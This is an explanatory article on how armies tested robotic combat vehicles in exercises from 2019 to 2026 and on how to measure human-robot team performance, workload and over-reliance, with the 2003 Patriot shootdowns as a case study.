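The US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle programme set out to develop scout and fighting vehicles that soldiers would control from another vehicle. The Army tested the idea with soldiers repeatedly from 2019, so the programme is one of the best-documented cases of robots in exercises.

The U.S. Army began this work on computers. In September 2019, 30 soldiers from the 4th Infantry Division spent five days fighting a simulated enemy in a video-game environment, attacking and defending in open country and in towns. According to the U.S. Army's *3rd virtual experiment informs future manned-unmanned teaming missions* (2019), the Army wanted to know how soldiers coped with weak signals, how to organise the unit, and whether a light robot could do as well as a heavier, better-protected one with the same weapons. One infantryman reported that robots could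 mark targets for other robots to hit with missiles.

Simulation has its usual limits, but it is a cheap way to compare crew layouts and formations before anybody builds them, and the Army still uses it. Military Times describes a study in which 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation, running a mixed group of ground robots and aircraft against a human-controlled enemy. The soldiers adapted quickly and coordinated well under the conditions the researchers tested.

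#### Fort Carson, 2020

Roque reported in *Covid-19* that the pandemic delayed the first live experiment, which was due in March and April 2020. It took place that summer at Fort Carson, Colorado. According to Janes, soldiers from the 4th Infantry Division used two control vehicles, based on the Bradley fighting vehicle, to direct four surrogate robots built from M113 personnel carriers. Their main task was reconnaissance at section and platoon level.

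The soldiers liked a map display that showed where they and the robots were. The robots could find their own way to a point on the map, and the machine gun designed for them could clear its own jams. But the software that picked out targets worked only when the vehicle stood still, and the gun was not steady enough on rough ground.

Terrain caused the most instructive failures. In Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles* (2020), an Army officer said that a robot could not tell whether a puddle was two inches deep or as deep as an ocean trench. Soldiers steering by remote control also had trouble, because they could not feel the vehicle tilt or sink into sand as a driver on board would. A sergeant asked for a camera that pointed downwards on slopes. Crews also wanted to hear the robot so they would know whether it was making noise an enemy could detect. *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental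 Muster*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports that the link between robot and controller reached a little over a kilometre on flat ground and was hardest to extend in dense forest.

For the next phase, the Army added tethered drones to relay the signal, hoping for a range of 1,500 to 2,000 metres in good conditions. According to *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022), the Army also concluded that robots could extend a unit's reach once reliable control links, stabilised sensors and weapons, and autonomous movement had matured. A crew of two could fight from a vehicle, but had too much to keep track of in long operations.

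#### The Joint Readiness Training Center, 2021

In September 2021, the Army gave two eight-wheeled surrogate robotic vehicles to the resident opposing force at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The opposing force, a battalion of the 509th Infantry, used them against a brigade of the 101st Airborne. Breaking Defense's *In first, Army soldiers fight with, and against, robotic vehicles in training* describes the exercise in unusual detail.

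The opposing force sent a robot down a road to draw fire. When soldiers of the 101st shot at it, they revealed their positions, and the opposing force called in simulated artillery. Robots also denied a helicopter landing zone and blocked a road junction. Blocking the junction took two robots and five soldiers, where the Army would normally have used a platoon of about 36. However, nobody reported running the same task with a platoon to compare how long each could hold the junction.

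The network became congested when a brigade and a battalion used it; in earlier trials it had carried only the traffic of a platoon or a company. A small drone tethered to one robot also buzzed so loudly that the 101st delayed a mission for three hours, thinking an enemy drone was nearby. A range test would probably not have revealed this problem, because it arose only when soldiers heard the noise and didn't know what it was.

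Major Cory Wallace, who led the Army's work on the vehicles, drew two requirements from the exercise. Robots have to keep up with soldiers over the same ground, because nobody will have time in combat to attach a tow bar. They also need to run on battery power while keeping watch, because a running generator would reveal their position.

#### Germany and Fort Hood, 2022

An opposing force used robots again in June 2022, at Hohenfels in Germany. The exercise involved 5,600 troops from more than ten countries, according to *US Army tests ground robotics in multinational exercise* (Aliotta, 2022). A battalion of the 4th Infantry Regiment played the enemy and used the robots to breach obstacles and raid a helicopter refuelling point. Operators covered the refuelling point with smoke from a robot's generator. The attack helicopters could not take off until the smoke cleared, so they could not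 interfere with the opposing force's air assault.

The raid was a clever use of the machine, though a crewed vehicle with a smoke generator might have done the same at more risk to its crew. On the other side, the training unit carried supplies in robotic trucks. Mobility Engineering Technology's *US Army Tests Ground Robotics in Multinational Exercise* reports that the trucks needed fewer soldiers, but doesn't say how many fewer or mention any breakdowns. Afterwards, the team worked out how an enemy could counter what its robots had done best.

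The largest experiment followed at Fort Hood, Texas, in July and August. The 1st Squadron, 7th Cavalry Regiment, used six control vehicles and 12 robots in four platoons, three times as many vehicles as at Fort Carson. The squadron first trained on the vehicles, then moved on to tactical scenarios and situational exercises, according to the U.S. Army's *Cavalry troopers explore future of robotics at Fort Hood* (2022). Soldiers from the 3rd Cavalry Regiment played the enemy while the squadron scouted and guarded other forces in heat and dust.

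Wallace said that the Army had designed the experiment to expose the prototypes' weaknesses so that it could fix them. The Army's article from the time names none of those weaknesses, but it quotes a network specialist who had heard soldiers say they were starting to feel comfortable sending robots on risky reconnaissance. Engineers still had five weeks of feedback to analyse and were already moving the vehicles to new modular driving software. An outside reader can learn less from this account than from the reports on the much smaller trial at Fort Carson, which list what went wrong.

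#### Two control vehicles or three

The squadron tried again in July 2024 at the same post, then called Fort Cavazos. By then the Army had narrowed the programme to a single light vehicle. One platoon ran four robots from two control vehicles, the same ratio as at Fort Carson and Fort Hood. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) reports that the soldiers found two control vehicles were too few to operate well and to use separate radio networks. They used three control vehicles in September at the National Training Center in California.

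Soldiers identified a problem during the exercise, and within about two months they had reorganised the platoon and were trying the new arrangement in a larger exercise. However, if each control vehicle has the same crew, the platoon now needs 50% more people to direct the same four robots.

### The robotics platoon at Project Convergence

The experimental platoon at Fort Benning had 18 soldiers. Nine ran the ground section, with three armed vehicles and two robotic dogs, and five flew drones. In March 2024 the platoon joined Project Convergence, a large Army experiment at the National Training Center, and worked for a cavalry squadron and a parachute battalion against the centre's opposing force.

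Young and Winstead report that the drones destroyed entire platoons and armoured vehicles before soldiers had fired a shot. The ground robots drew enemy fire away from soldiers, but they could not go far from their operators unless a drone relayed the signal, and they needed sturdier construction and more power. The Army had proposed tethered drones four years earlier to overcome the short radio range seen at Fort Carson, but the armed vehicles still couldn't move with them in the air, so operators had to fly other drones ahead to check the ground.

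The article describes the platoon's own experience and argues for giving battalions such platoons, but does not say how many battles the platoon fought or how many robots it lost. This makes its account of the successes less persuasive than its list of difficulties, which the writers had little reason to invent.

### The 2026 trials

#### Hunter Wolf and the robotic breach

Bell's brigade took its robots to Fort Polk in April 2026. One was the Hunter Wolf, a ground vehicle that the Army has selected to carry infantry equipment. An artillery battery used it to move cases over rugged ground (Diallo, 2026, *101st Airborne Division Air Assault Soldiers utilize Hunter Wolf UGV logistics*). The same battery mounted a remotely operated .50-calibre machine gun on a Hunter Wolf and used it to keep watch (Hewitt, 2026, *101st uses Hunter Wolf UGV at JRTC for unmanned logistics and security*).

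Bell expected the opposing force to hunt his howitzers. He said that the robot covered ground where he had no soldiers and freed troops for the attack, and he praised how its sensors performed in all weather. The robot would have freed just as many soldiers if nobody had attacked it, so a tester judging it as a guard would also need to know how often the enemy approached and how often the robot detected them.

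The brigade also attacked a trench, sending robots ahead of the riflemen. Drones struck the defences in waves and dropped smoke, and two ground vehicles carried explosive charges to the mines and wire. Bell counted 35 drones and a little over 100 pounds of explosive, and said that every target had been hit before the riflemen arrived. The breach showed that the unit could carry out a complicated sequence with real explosives. Because it was a live-fire event, however, the plan was not tested against an opposing force that could shoot back from the trench or move its jammers.

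Bell told Breaking Defense that ground robots needed to be more robust to avoid getting stuck, and that his soldiers needed practice driving them (*How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots*, 2026). In a separate exercise during the rotation, one soldier tried to control three drones at once, and it "didn't work that well." The brigade tried again in Montana, at an event where two teams fight each other with new equipment (Bless, *101st Airborne Division Soldiers and Equipment participate in BattleLab 26.2*, 2026). Bell said that one operator there controlled five drones.

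DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) also covers the breach and the armed robot. Like the other articles, it relies on Bell for what happened, so most of the story comes from one witness even though several independent outlets carried it.

#### Project Sandhills 2.0

At Fort Bragg, North Carolina, the 20th Engineer Brigade has been experimenting since late 2022 with autonomous machines that clear mines and obstacles. The latest round, Sandhills 2.0, ran from 17 to 28 August 2026. Soldiers planned routes on a screen and sent self-driving Ford F-250 pickups to breach an obstacle. Drones looked for mines, while a shotgun turret on another truck shot at other drones. The Army had given earlier breaching vehicles to Ukraine, where small attack drones are common, and Janes reports that the Army added the turret because such drones could wreck a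 breach.

Allums (2026), in *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield*, reports that the trucks cleared the obstacles and that the turret hit drones within seconds. The article includes no failures and no number of attempts. An Axios reporter watched the turret destroy two flying targets (*At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"*, 2026), which confirms that it can work, but readers still can't tell whether it hit two out of two or two out of 20. An earlier event in June focused on data links and networks (Hernandez, 2026, *20th Engineer Brigade Sandhills Project*), so the brigade evidently regards the radio link as a weak point.

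#### Haraka Storm

In 2025, the British Army tried the Gereon, a tracked robot from ARX Robotics, during Haraka Storm, an exercise in Kenya. An anti-tank platoon of the Royal Regiment of Scotland used one while playing the enemy. *UGVs put to the test*, an article in the Army's magazine *Soldier*, reports that the troops covered the robot with foliage and sent it up to 10 kilometres forward to watch the other side. It found an armoured vehicle (an imitation, according to Calibre Defence's *Haraka Storm*) and passed the location to headquarters, which directed an attack drone at the vehicle.

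The platoon commander said that the robot took about 40 minutes to get into position, much faster than a patrol, and that opponents found it very hard to spot. Both claims would be easy to check. The platoon could time a patrol along the same route, and observers could record how many opposing soldiers passed within view of the robot and how many noticed it.

In 2026, two Gereons joined another Haraka Storm and sent their data straight into ASGARD, the British Army's digital targeting network. New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* repeats ARX's claim that this made finding and striking targets ten times faster, but gives no baseline for the comparison. The ratio would mean very little if the older figure came from another exercise with different targets.

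### How strong the evidence is

Most of these accounts describe only a few events. One robotic breach succeeded, but a single success is almost no guide to how often such breaches would work. Forces News reported that Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 9,000 missions with ground robots in March 2026, or about 290 a day. Those missions are a much better source of information about what breaks, although the count does not show how many succeeded. Military Times notes that most of the robots are remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, and soldiers also steered many of the robots in the American exercises. A successful mission under remote control is weak evidence that the robot could have done it alone.

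Manufacturers' staff were often present at these exercises. A photograph in *20th Engineer Brigade Sandhills Project* (Fischer, 2026) shows civilian operators flying the drones at the June event at Fort Bragg, and soldiers and developers worked side by side in August. Having company staff there is sensible when the aim is to improve a prototype, but it leaves open whether the soldiers could have managed without them. Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya* reports that Scottish soldiers operated two drone systems for 18 days without direct help from the developer, but its source was an employee of that developer who had worked alongside the troops. Testers can settle whether soldiers need such help by keeping company staff off site for the last few days and counting the missions that fail.

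Publicity also affects the record, because Army press officers wrote many of these articles and journalists watched events that the Army had invited them to see. Armies have an incentive to show robots working, and the soldiers featured know that their commander will read the article. Reports that include failures, such as those from Fort Carson and Bell's briefing, therefore deserve more weight.

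### Comparing a unit with and without robots

None of the published accounts compares the same unit on the same missions with and without robots. Bell's brigade came close in its live-fire training, where each unit made its first attempts without its digital systems and added them afterwards. Bell wanted soldiers to keep their basic skills, and he observed that the technology then made them faster. But the soldiers had also had more practice by then, which biased the comparison in favour of the technology.

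Suppose a platoon receives its supplies by truck on Monday in 90 minutes and by robot on Tuesday in 75. If knowing the ground saves 10 minutes on the second day, the robot accounts for only five of the 15. A team can deal with this by changing the order. Four platoons might each carry out four missions:

| Platoons | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 | Mission 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Robot | Truck | Truck | Robot |
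| B and D | Truck | Robot | Robot | Truck |

If practice makes each mission five minutes quicker than the last, platoon A saves 0 and 15 minutes on its robot missions and 5 and 10 minutes on its truck missions. Both total 15 minutes, so practice doesn't bias the comparison. If people instead learn most of what they need on the first day, starting two of the platoons with the truck helps keep the comparison fair.

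For a fair comparison, both versions of the platoon should have the same number of people, counting handlers, escorts and mechanics, and the same amount of training time. The team chooses the measures beforehand, such as whether the supplies arrive within 90 minutes, how many soldiers the opposing force "kills", and how many hours of work each delivery takes. The opposing force has the same aim each time but can change its methods, because it learns too.

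Each platoon's first two missions form one pair and its last two another, which gives eight pairs. If the robot made no difference, platoons would do better with it in at least seven of the eight pairs only about 3.5 per cent of the time, so that result would be fairly strong evidence in its favour. They would do better with it in at least six pairs about 14 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, which is optimistic because each platoon supplies two of them.

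Sixteen missions at two a day would take up eight of the ten days that Bell's brigade spent fighting at Fort Polk. Units also go to exercises to prepare for real operations. The infantry battalion in the 2026 Haraka Storm was building up to a tour in Estonia, according to Forces News' *UK and Kenya resolve licence standoff over British Army training* (2026), and its commander would probably not want to spend the exercise repeating resupply runs. A smaller comparison at home, on one task that matters to the force, is more practical.

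### The case for learning first

Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the Fort Carson experiment, called it "100% successful because we learned." That is a reasonable description of an experiment that, like the RACER trial at Fort Knox, was meant to show the Army what to work on next, but it is meaningless as a test result because no outcome could have counted as a failure.

A few runs can be enough to reveal a problem. The drone that delayed a mission for three hours did so only once, but that was enough to show that a robot's noise can change what an enemy does. Deciding that two control vehicles were too few required no statistical analysis either. The team behind the robots in Germany concluded that it learned more in two weeks at a large training centre than in a year of smaller trials. The team was judging its own work, but the network congestion at Fort Polk supports its conclusion,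 because a platoon-sized trial could not have produced that much traffic. Waiting for a matched comparison before letting soldiers use the machines would have delayed all of these discoveries.

According to Military Times, Dave Rowland, a retired Army colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, want brigades to train at home with large numbers of autonomous systems before the technology is perfect, so that units find the failures and adjust their tactics before they reach a training centre. Such an exercise would still benefit from the unit writing down its questions in advance, along with what it would change for each answer, and publishing what failed as well as what worked.

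Problems arise when an experiment is used to recommend fielding a system. Captain Denny Drummey, the operations officer for Sandhills, called its systems a "fight-tonight" capability. That claim is about how reliably soldiers could use them in combat, and two weeks on prepared lanes with the developers present can't support it. The project's leaders were then planning further assessments before an exercise at the National Training Center that autumn, according to Biesecker's *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan*. An opposing force there could shoot the trucks before they reached the minefield, which the targets at Fort Bragg could not do.

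## Measuring how people and machine perform together

A robot that does well by itself can still make a poor team with soldiers. Suppose one resupply robot completes 95 of 100 deliveries unaided but gives no warning before the other five go wrong, so its handler rescues only one of them. A more cautious robot completes only 90 unaided, but it stops and calls its handler when it is unsure, and the handler rescues eight of the remaining ten. The cautious robot and its handler therefore deliver 98 loads, compared with 96 for the first pair. But the cautious robot also interrupts its handler at least eight times, which may matter more than the two extra loads if the handler should be watching for the enemy.

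When scoring the robot alone, testers should still count a delivery as a failure if the handler helps. The handler and robot together need a separate score that counts a delivery saved by the handler as a success and records how much of the handler's attention it took.

### What the US manual requires

Under the Department of Defense's December 2024 manual, operational testers must evaluate how well people and the system work together. They must find out whether users can interpret the system's actions and can predict them across the whole operating envelope and at the moments when the system leaves it. They must check whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react soon enough to prevent a bad outcome. They also assess usability, the instructions and support that users receive, how quickly the system responds to users, and how often it does something nobody intended.

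Two of the manual's criteria could mislead a team that followed them literally. "Workload" in its list means how much work the system can handle, so a team could report it without measuring the load on the soldier, although the manual calls elsewhere for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. The other criterion is whether confidence exists between the user and the system. A soldier who is confident in an unreliable robot would meet this criterion, so testers need to compare confidence with performance.

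The manual leaves the choice of method to the testers. Some common choices are:

| What to measure | How to collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether users can predict the robot's actions | Pause a simulation and ask what the robot will do next | The questions show users what to watch for |
| Whether they notice unexpected behaviour | Stage a fault and log when the user reports it | Users who expect a fault look harder than they would on a long patrol |
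| Whether they react in time | Log the fault, the user's command and the robot's response on one clock | A safe trial leaves out the danger and fatigue that affect reactions |
| Usability | Questionnaire, with a count of mistaken inputs | Soldiers get used to poor controls and stop complaining about them |
| Workload | Questionnaire, physiological sensor or log of interventions | No single method separates a demanding task from a tired or inattentive soldier |

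### Predicting, noticing and reacting

In the situation awareness global assessment technique, testers pause a simulation, hide the display and ask participants what is happening and what will happen next. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) describes an experiment in which 66 people oversaw simulated ground vehicles. The researchers paused each of two sessions five times to ask about each vehicle. Testers can't freeze a live robot or an opposing force this way, but an observer can ask a handler a quick question over the radio.

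The questions also have to be hard enough that a handler can't answer them reliably without understanding the robot. If the resupply robot drives straight on at nine junctions out of ten, a handler who always answers "straight on" will be right 90 per cent of the time. The team should put more of its questions just before the robot turns, stops or asks for help, and report those answers separately. It should also run some missions without pauses for questions, to check whether the questions make people more attentive.

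Being able to predict what a robot will do does not guarantee that the team will perform well. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) cites a search-and-rescue experiment in which people came to understand their robot partner better, but the team did not necessarily perform better. A handler may know why a robot is about to take the wrong fork but be too busy to stop it.

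To measure how well handlers notice faults, testers can make the robot do something wrong but harmless, such as following yesterday's route, and log how long the handler takes to report it. They should do this rarely and without warning. They also need to count false alarms, because a handler who stops the robot every minute will catch nearly every fault but get little done.

Eye tracking can help explain why a commander missed a fault. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) describes a simulated convoy-protection mission with eye tracking, in which a commander worked with three 70-inch displays and a 55-inch touchscreen table. A commander with that much to monitor may never look at a warning. Eye tracking can show whether the commander looked at it, but not whether the commander understood it.

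A handler's reaction time is informative only when compared with the time available to react. Suppose a robot travelling at 4 metres per second steers by mistake towards a crate 12 metres ahead. It needs 5 metres to stop, so the handler has 7 metres, or 1.75 seconds, to notice the error and press the stop button. Even if handlers averaged 1.5 seconds over 20 trials, they could have taken longer than 1.75 seconds in five of them, and the robot would have hit the crate a quarter of the time. The team should therefore report the share of reactions that came in time, with the average as extra detail.

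### Measuring the load on the soldier

The usual workload questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index, asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Soldiers can fill it in within a few minutes of finishing a mission, and testers can compare the scores across missions. But each rating covers the whole mission, so an hour of quiet driving with three frantic minutes in the middle may get a moderate score, even though an accident would be most likely in those three minutes.

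*Teammates Instead of Tools*, which reviews earlier research, reports that operators may neglect to monitor an autonomous system when their other work peaks. In one set of simulated surveillance missions, a single operator controlled four vehicles in a benign setting. The operator's workload exceeded acceptable limits for most of the mission, and performance suffered, particularly when the operator had to communicate. An unreliable machine can also increase workload because operators do more of its work by hand.

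Testers can look for peaks in workload by asking the handler for a one-to-ten rating every few minutes, though each request is another interruption. They can also give the handler a small second job, such as answering a call sign on the radio. If the answers slow from two seconds to eight while the robot works its way around a roadblock, the robot is probably taking most of the handler's attention. The second job should be one the handler would really have, or it becomes an artificial burden.

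Heart rate, pupil size and electrical activity in the brain can all change with mental effort, and sensors can record them throughout a mission without anyone having to question the soldier. But heart rate also rises when a soldier climbs a hill in body armour, and pupils respond to light. *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study of brain signals in people who oversaw a simulated robot arm on a screen. Such signals are much easier to record from a seated volunteer in a laboratory than from a soldier running in a helmet. In the field, sensor data is most useful for showing when something changed, so that the analyst can check the video and ask the soldier about it.

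The easiest record to collect is the log of interventions, which lists every time the handler stopped, steered or corrected the robot. The count can fall because the robot has improved or because the handler has stopped paying attention. To tell which, an analyst has to review the whole mission and separate necessary interventions, unnecessary ones, and cases where the robot needed help but the handler didn't intervene. The log omits these missed interventions, so the analyst has to look for them in the video and the robot's own records.

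Usability problems often show up in the same log. If handlers repeatedly enter a route, cancel it and enter it again, the screen is probably confusing, even if they give it a good rating afterwards. To test the instructions, the team can give a soldier a stalled robot and its manual, and time how long the soldier takes to fix it without help from the company's engineers.

#### When the measures disagree

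Using several measures together gives a fuller picture, though their results often conflict. The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* describes a simulated gunnery team from which researchers collected questionnaires and data on behaviour, performance, communications and physiology to find which could measure trust. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, applied measures of team trust to the crews at Fort Carson in 2020 during live-fire gunnery and situational exercises, so such measures can also be used outside laboratories.

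*When robots reshape teams* reports a search-and-rescue experiment in which trust, workload and performance did not change together. Mission commanders trusted the team's navigator significantly less when the team included a robot, but safety officers did not. Neither group reported a significant change in workload. Teams found an average of 4.7 victims without the robot and 4.2 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

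That last result leaves open whether the robot made a difference, because the reported statistics are compatible with anything from a gain of about a quarter of a victim per mission to a loss of 1.3. A rescue service would care a great deal about losing one victim in four or five. To show that a robot does not harm a team's performance, a force has to decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept and then run enough missions to rule out a larger one.

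Radio traffic is another source of evidence about a team. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory and Arizona State University examined 11 ways of assessing communication in teams of people and machines, according to AFCEA. Baker, one of the researchers, said much of the existing work covered teams of two to four people, usually with no more than one autonomous system. An Army platoon may have 20 or 30 soldiers and several vehicles, so measures developed on small teams may not work there without changes.

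### Thirteen soldiers and a mixed formation

The two-week simulation with 13 soldiers, which the Army Research Laboratory reported on 30 September 2026, involved a larger combination of machines. According to Military Times, the soldiers fought a human-controlled enemy using one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles and an aircraft from the Army's planned next generation of helicopters. They also shared "launched effects", small drones that a larger vehicle or aircraft releases.

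The soldiers coordinated well, and their ratings of their own workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. The researchers took the stable ratings as a sign that soldiers can work with such a formation without an unsustainable mental burden, at least under the conditions they tested.

The stable rating is encouraging, because the simulated operator with four vehicles had been overloaded in a much easier setting. But the soldiers had two weeks of practice, which could have offset the added difficulty if the harder missions came later. An average rating can also stay level when a drone operator is overloaded and a driver is bored.

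The small number of soldiers also limits the claim. Even if none of the 13 had reported being overloaded, the overload rate among similar soldiers could be as high as about 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure is probably too low, because it is calculated as if the soldiers were independent, when they worked in one formation and could help each other.

Military Times reports no workload scores, error counts or comparison-group results, so its article doesn't show how well the formation fought. It notes that the study tested one formation in a simulation and did not show that a brigade could manoeuvre autonomously. A separate Army Research Laboratory study of robotic reconnaissance listed trust, communications, shared understanding and mental load as subjects for more research. The article adds that these matter most when the enemy disrupts communications.

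Workload may also stay stable because soldiers stop checking what their robots report. They then have less to do, and their workload ratings may stay low while their mistakes increase. To rule this out, testers need to know which reports the soldiers accepted and whether they were right to accept them.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an incorrect output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. The person makes both errors, although the machine's design may encourage them. A test can measure them only if someone knows the correct answer to each case.

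Suppose a reconnaissance robot flags 100 vehicles as enemy, and 80 of them are. The other 20 belong to civilians or friendly troops. Soldiers look at each image and accept or reject the call. If they reject it, they treat the vehicle as harmless, so every rejection reverses the outcome. Two groups of soldiers judge the same 100 calls:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right calls accepted | 76 | 72 |
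| Right calls rejected (under-reliance) | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong calls accepted (over-reliance) | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong calls rejected | 6 | 14 |
| Vehicles that the team judges correctly | 82 | 86 |

The robot would have been right 80 times without any soldiers. The improvement soldiers add is the number of wrong calls they reject minus the number of right calls they reject. That is 6 − 4, or 2, for group A and 14 − 8, or 6, for group B. Group B does better even though it rejects twice as many right calls, because it also rejects many more wrong ones.

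The totals understate the difference between the groups. Group A accepted 70 per cent of the wrong calls and rejected 5 per cent of the right ones, while group B accepted 30 per cent of the wrong calls and rejected 10 per cent of the right ones. Group A would therefore treat 14 civilian or friendly vehicles as targets. Group B would treat six that way but would let four more enemy vehicles pass than group A. Which result is better depends on the mission, so the commander should see both error rates before deciding.

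The overall acceptance rate is a poor substitute for these figures because it does not show whether soldiers reject the robot's mistakes. Even an acceptance rate that matches the robot's accuracy does not show that their trust is calibrated. Suppose a robot is right on 80 of 100 calls and soldiers accept 80 calls at random. On average, they would accept 64 right calls and reject only four wrong ones, so the team would be right 68 times. If they accepted every call, it would be right 80 times. Soldiers can tell which calls to reject only if they have some information that the robot lacks or used badly.

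The test also needs a group that works without the robot. If soldiers in that group judge 88 of the same 100 vehicles correctly, then the robot's advice makes even group B less accurate. The robot might still be worth having if it finds vehicles that the soldiers would have missed, or finds them sooner, but the test would have to measure that separately. The table also leaves out enemy vehicles that the robot failed to flag.

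When a task has more than two possible answers, such as identifying a type of vehicle, a soldier who rejects the robot's answer of "tank" still has to work out what the vehicle is. Suppose soldiers find the correct answer for only half of the wrong calls they reject, and answer wrongly whenever they reject a right call. Groups A and B are then each right 79 times (76 + 3 for A, 72 + 7 for B), slightly worse than the robot alone.

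#### How many errors the test needs

The number of wrong calls limits what the test can show about over-reliance. The example has only 20, so the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for group A's rate of accepting them runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. If both groups were equally prone to accept wrong calls, a gap as large as 14 accepted against six would still arise about 3 per cent of the time. The gap between 82 and 86 could easily be due to chance. Both calculations assume independent judgements, so one soldier should not make all 100 decisions.

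The more reliable a robot is, the longer it takes to test whether soldiers catch its mistakes. A robot that is right 98 per cent of the time makes two wrong calls in every 100, so testers would need about 1,000 calls to collect 20 errors. They can save time by replaying recorded missions with extra errors added, but soldiers who see too many errors will become suspicious, and the test will then underestimate how readily they would accept a rare one in the field. One compromise is to keep errors rare, use many soldiers and show each of them only a few staged mistakes.

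Reliance should also change with the conditions. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a task in which people worked with a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. The system was right 84 per cent of the time in one condition and 67 per cent in the other, and the researchers did not tell participants either figure. Participants could accept a classification or first review the data behind it, along with the system's stated confidence. A test team could adapt this design for the robot's performance map. Soldiers with calibrated trust should check a larger share of the robot's calls at night in dust than by day in clear air. If they check the same share in both, they are probably relying on habit.

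#### What people say and what they do

Questionnaires about trust are quick, but soldiers may say one thing and do another under pressure. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), eight soldiers worked with a robot in virtual reality. At a workshop a week later, participants said that soldiers would rely on a robot's advice, such as which casualty to help first, only if they had profound trust in how it worked. To check this, testers would have to watch what soldiers do when a robot they distrust gives advice and they have ten seconds to act on it.

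Logged decisions are closer to actual behaviour. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* used a simulation in which 32 volunteers guided aircraft past enemy fire while a software agent recommended routes. The volunteers could accept, reject or ignore each recommendation, and the researchers measured trust by these choices. An ignored recommendation is ambiguous, because the person may have distrusted it or never seen it. The finding in the study's title also suggests that an agent's apparent rank and manner can affect trust. Testers should therefore use the display and voice that soldiers will have in service. The researchers recruited the volunteers through Facebook, so the result may not carry over to soldiers, who are used to taking rank seriously.

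Accepting the robot's call doesn't prove that a soldier relied on it, since the soldier may have reached the same conclusion independently. On some trials, testers can ask for the soldier's own judgement before showing the robot's call. Switching from a right answer to the robot's wrong one is clear evidence of over-reliance.

Making soldiers approve more of the robot's actions adds work, which limits its value as a remedy. Several soldiers in the virtual-reality trial said that human control was important but should not increase their workload through constant approvals. A handler who has to approve 200 actions an hour has 18 seconds for each and little time for anything else, and will probably start pressing "yes" without reading the requests.

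### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq show that people can die when operators accept a machine's wrong answer. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew checked for a friendly identification signal and got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. They had about a minute to decide,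 believed they were under attack, and fired. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

A person decided to fire at the Tornado, so having a human in the loop did not prevent the accident. But over-reliance was only one of several causes. The battery also lacked much of its communications equipment, which left the crew without a wider picture of the aircraft around them. They had a minute to act, no identification signal and no one to ask, so they had little basis for rejecting the computer's classification.

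*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation could be fatal. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

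With those numbers, even a very small error rate would have been dangerous. If, for illustration, the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missile warnings alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the warnings would have been false, even though the software had classified 99.99 per cent of friendly sorties correctly. A crew therefore needs to know how often a warning is right, as well as how often the software recognises a friendly aircraft.

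The British inquiry also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. Testers could have measured the effect in a simulator by showing crews several hours of ordinary air traffic, including an occasional friendly aircraft that the software labelled as a missile, and counting how often they fired at the friendly aircraft. The session would also need some simulated enemy missiles, because otherwise a crew that never fired would get a perfect score.

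## Training the robot's handlers during testing

A force can reduce the risk of errors like the Patriot crew's by having the soldiers who will direct a system join engineers in training and testing it, so that the soldiers see its mistakes firsthand. Wood (2026) argues for this approach in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, using military working dogs as his model.

### Reliable without being transparent

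Wood is concerned with opaque systems, in which people can see what goes in and what comes out but can't follow the steps between. A handler may never learn why a robot with a large neural network took the left fork. Engineers can add software that generates explanations, but Wood doubts this is enough, because the handler still has to decide whether to believe an explanation, and a wrong one may damage trust more than having none.

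Soldiers already rely on partners whose reasoning they can't inspect, including dogs and each other. Dogs sometimes disobey, but they can learn complicated tasks and do them reliably. According to Wood, handlers cope because long practice with a dog teaches them to sense when it is likely to misbehave, though they often can't say how they know. He thinks pilots and tank commanders develop a similar feel for their machines.

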